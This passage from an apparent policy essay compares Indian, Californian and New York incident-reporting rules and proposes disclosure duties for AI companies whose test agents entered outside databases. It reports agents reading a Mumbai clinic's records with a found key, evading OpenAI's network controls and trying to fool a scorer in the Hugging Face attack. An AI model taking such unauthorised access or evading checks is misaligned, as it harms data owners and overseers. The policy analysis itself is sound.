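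Eight days later, on 23 October, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law and further regulation. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain the change. The advisory is an obvious possible reason, although Vaishnaw had promised the consultation before CERT-In published it. He also urged the countries with leading AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. These could eventually include rules for tests, but he did not set out any draft obligations.

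The consultation paper did not appear in the promised month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry, known as MeitY, attributed the delay to developments in advanced models. Krishnan's and Vaishnaw's reported on-the-record remarks are evidence that India is considering an AI law, but not that it has proposed compulsory disclosure by AI companies. An anonymous official's account of what the paper will contain would not establish such a proposal until the government published the paper.

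Two narrower initiatives also do not close the gap. India's telecom regulator has proposed that telecom companies using AI report critical and high-severity incidents, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). Comments were due by 27 November. The proposal concerns telecom companies' own use of AI, so it would not apply to a foreign laboratory whose agent entered a clinic's database. CERT-In's AI audit guidelines of early November do not state their legal basis, when they apply or the consequences of ignoring them, as Hindustan Times reported.

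### California and New York

Two American states already have laws that require AI companies to report incidents, but neither would clearly have covered the Indian cases. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

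The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, leading to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model, leading to death or injury
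- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

An agent that reads a few hundred invoices in Mumbai meets none of the first three definitions because it causes no severe harm. The definitions do not require the harm to occur in California. The fourth could apply to an agent that hid its activity from its developer, but CERT-In described no such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack is a closer case because agents evaded OpenAI's network controls and tried to fool a scorer. But lawyers could still argue about whether this deceived the developer and how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

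New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million. State legislators amended the law to bring it close to California's. Both laws focus on catastrophic risks, so New York's shorter deadline would help only if the incident was one the law covers.

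| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Must the reporter tell the owner of the system entered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In's 2022 Directions | A listed incident, including unauthorised access | 6 hours from noticing | CERT-In | No |
| India's 2025 data protection Rules, from May 2027 | A breach of personal data | Without delay, with details in 72 hours | The Data Protection Board and the people affected | The owner is usually the one reporting |
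| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | The state's emergency services office | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State | No |

Of the four rules in the table, India's 2022 Directions require reporting of by far the widest range of incidents. If they bind foreign AI companies, India already has a stricter reporting rule for this kind of accident than either American state has. None of the four rules would require an AI company to tell an Indian business that the company's agent had been in the business's database.

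On 16 November 2026, California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Such a claim depends on what a company did before an incident, unlike a reporting rule, which governs what it does afterwards. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to isolate their tests. That could also protect Indian organisations, even though a California court would not decide their claims.

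Lawsuits are a poor substitute for reporting, however, because owners cannot sue over an intrusion they never hear about. California knew whom to sue because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and OpenAI had publicly admitted that its agents were responsible.

### Compulsory or voluntary reporting

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that the AI company may be the only one that knows a system was accessed. In the disclosed cases, only the AI companies are known to have had evidence of the access, and they also had the most to lose from revealing it.

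A duty to disclose would also set a deadline. In Australia, OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the Medicare intrusion before it told the website's owner. That delay would have broken a six-hour, 72-hour or 15-day rule if one had applied.

Supporters of voluntary reporting can point out that it worked, at least partly. Providers searched their records and wrote to CERT-In, though they may have had no legal duty to do so. Heavy penalties or public naming could lead them to search less. A company that tells CERT-In its agent read an Indian database has also supplied most of the evidence for a compensation claim under section 43, so its lawyers might advise it to delay reporting until they know more, or to describe the event vaguely.

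This worry is reasonable, but careful drafting would address it better than leaving reporting voluntary. A law could reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and increase them for concealment, without changing the victim's right to compensation. It could also require companies to keep and search their test records.

Indian specialists disagreed about binding rules before the advisory. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured called for a regulator with "actual teeth", able to investigate incidents, order fixes and delay the release of unsafe models. Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X argued that India mostly uses models built elsewhere, and that a blanket law could burden Indian start-ups. Mangalwedhe would keep rules voluntary for those who build models and make them binding for those who use AI in areas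 such as lending and hiring.

That division does not cover the disclosed cases, because the agents were still under test and nobody had deployed them in India. The people whose records they read were not customers of the test. A rule limited to AI in use in India would miss such agents, while a rule limited to developers of the most capable models would put no burden on a start-up that builds an app with somebody else's model. Mangalwedhe's concern about small firms therefore supports a narrow rule more strongly than it supports having no rule.

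India cannot make such a rule work well alone. The companies known to have had comparable incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American, so Indian investigators might need records and witnesses from the United States. Goswamy, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in November, called the two governments' response an early test of whether they can manage the risks of frontier AI together. They can build on a 2011 agreement between CERT-In and the US Department of Homeland Security to exchange information on cyber threats. An American agency that received a report about an Indian system could pass it to CERT-In the same day.

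Cooperation can't fully replace law. An American agency can't pass on information that companies haven't given it, and California's current definitions might not require a company to report the Indian cases to the state. India would also depend on the goodwill of the US government, which has its own interest in the success of American AI companies. A disclosure duty in Indian law, with cooperation to enforce it, would be more reliable than either alone.

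### What a workable rule would have to define

A company should have to report whenever an agent it is running enters an outside system without the owner's permission, even if no one meant harm and the agent read few records. Requiring proof of harm would exclude nearly everything CERT-In described. The requirement should not cover pages that an owner has deliberately published, or companies would have to report ordinary web browsing. Companies could report failed attempts in a periodic summary, because agents may make a great many of them.

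A disclosure rule must also say who reports when several companies are involved. In Anthropic's cases, for example, the model was Anthropic's but the exercises came from Irregular. The company running the agent is the natural choice because it holds the records. The model's developer should have to report if it finds out first. One joint report should satisfy both companies' obligations.

When a reporting deadline expires depends on which event starts the clock. In an invented example, software flags a suspicious test run on 1 September. At 10 am on 3 September, a reviewer confirms that the agent used somebody's key to enter a real database. On 8 September, the testing company's staff learn that the database belongs to a company in Chennai. If the clock starts with the reviewer's confirmation, a six-hour deadline expires at 4 pm on 3 September and a 72-hour deadline at 10 am on 6 September,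 both before anyone knows that India is involved. A 15-day deadline would let the testing company wait until 18 September, leaving the key open to thieves for more than a week after staff knew whom to warn.

Two deadlines would solve this. The company could send a short first notice within 24 hours of identifying the owner or the country, and a full account later. The rule could also require it to tell its own national cyber agency within 72 hours of confirming the access if it still hadn't identified the owner, which would stop it from postponing the search. The company would also need a deadline for reviewing flagged runs, or a warning could go unread indefinitely.

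CERT-In is the obvious place to send a report in India because it already takes incident reports around the clock. The AI company should write to the system owner's security contact at the same time.

The notice to the owner should identify the exposed key or open role, give the times of access, list the records the agent read, and state whether the company or its contractors still hold copies. The owner needs the list of records to warn the right people, and from May 2027 it will have to warn them without delay.
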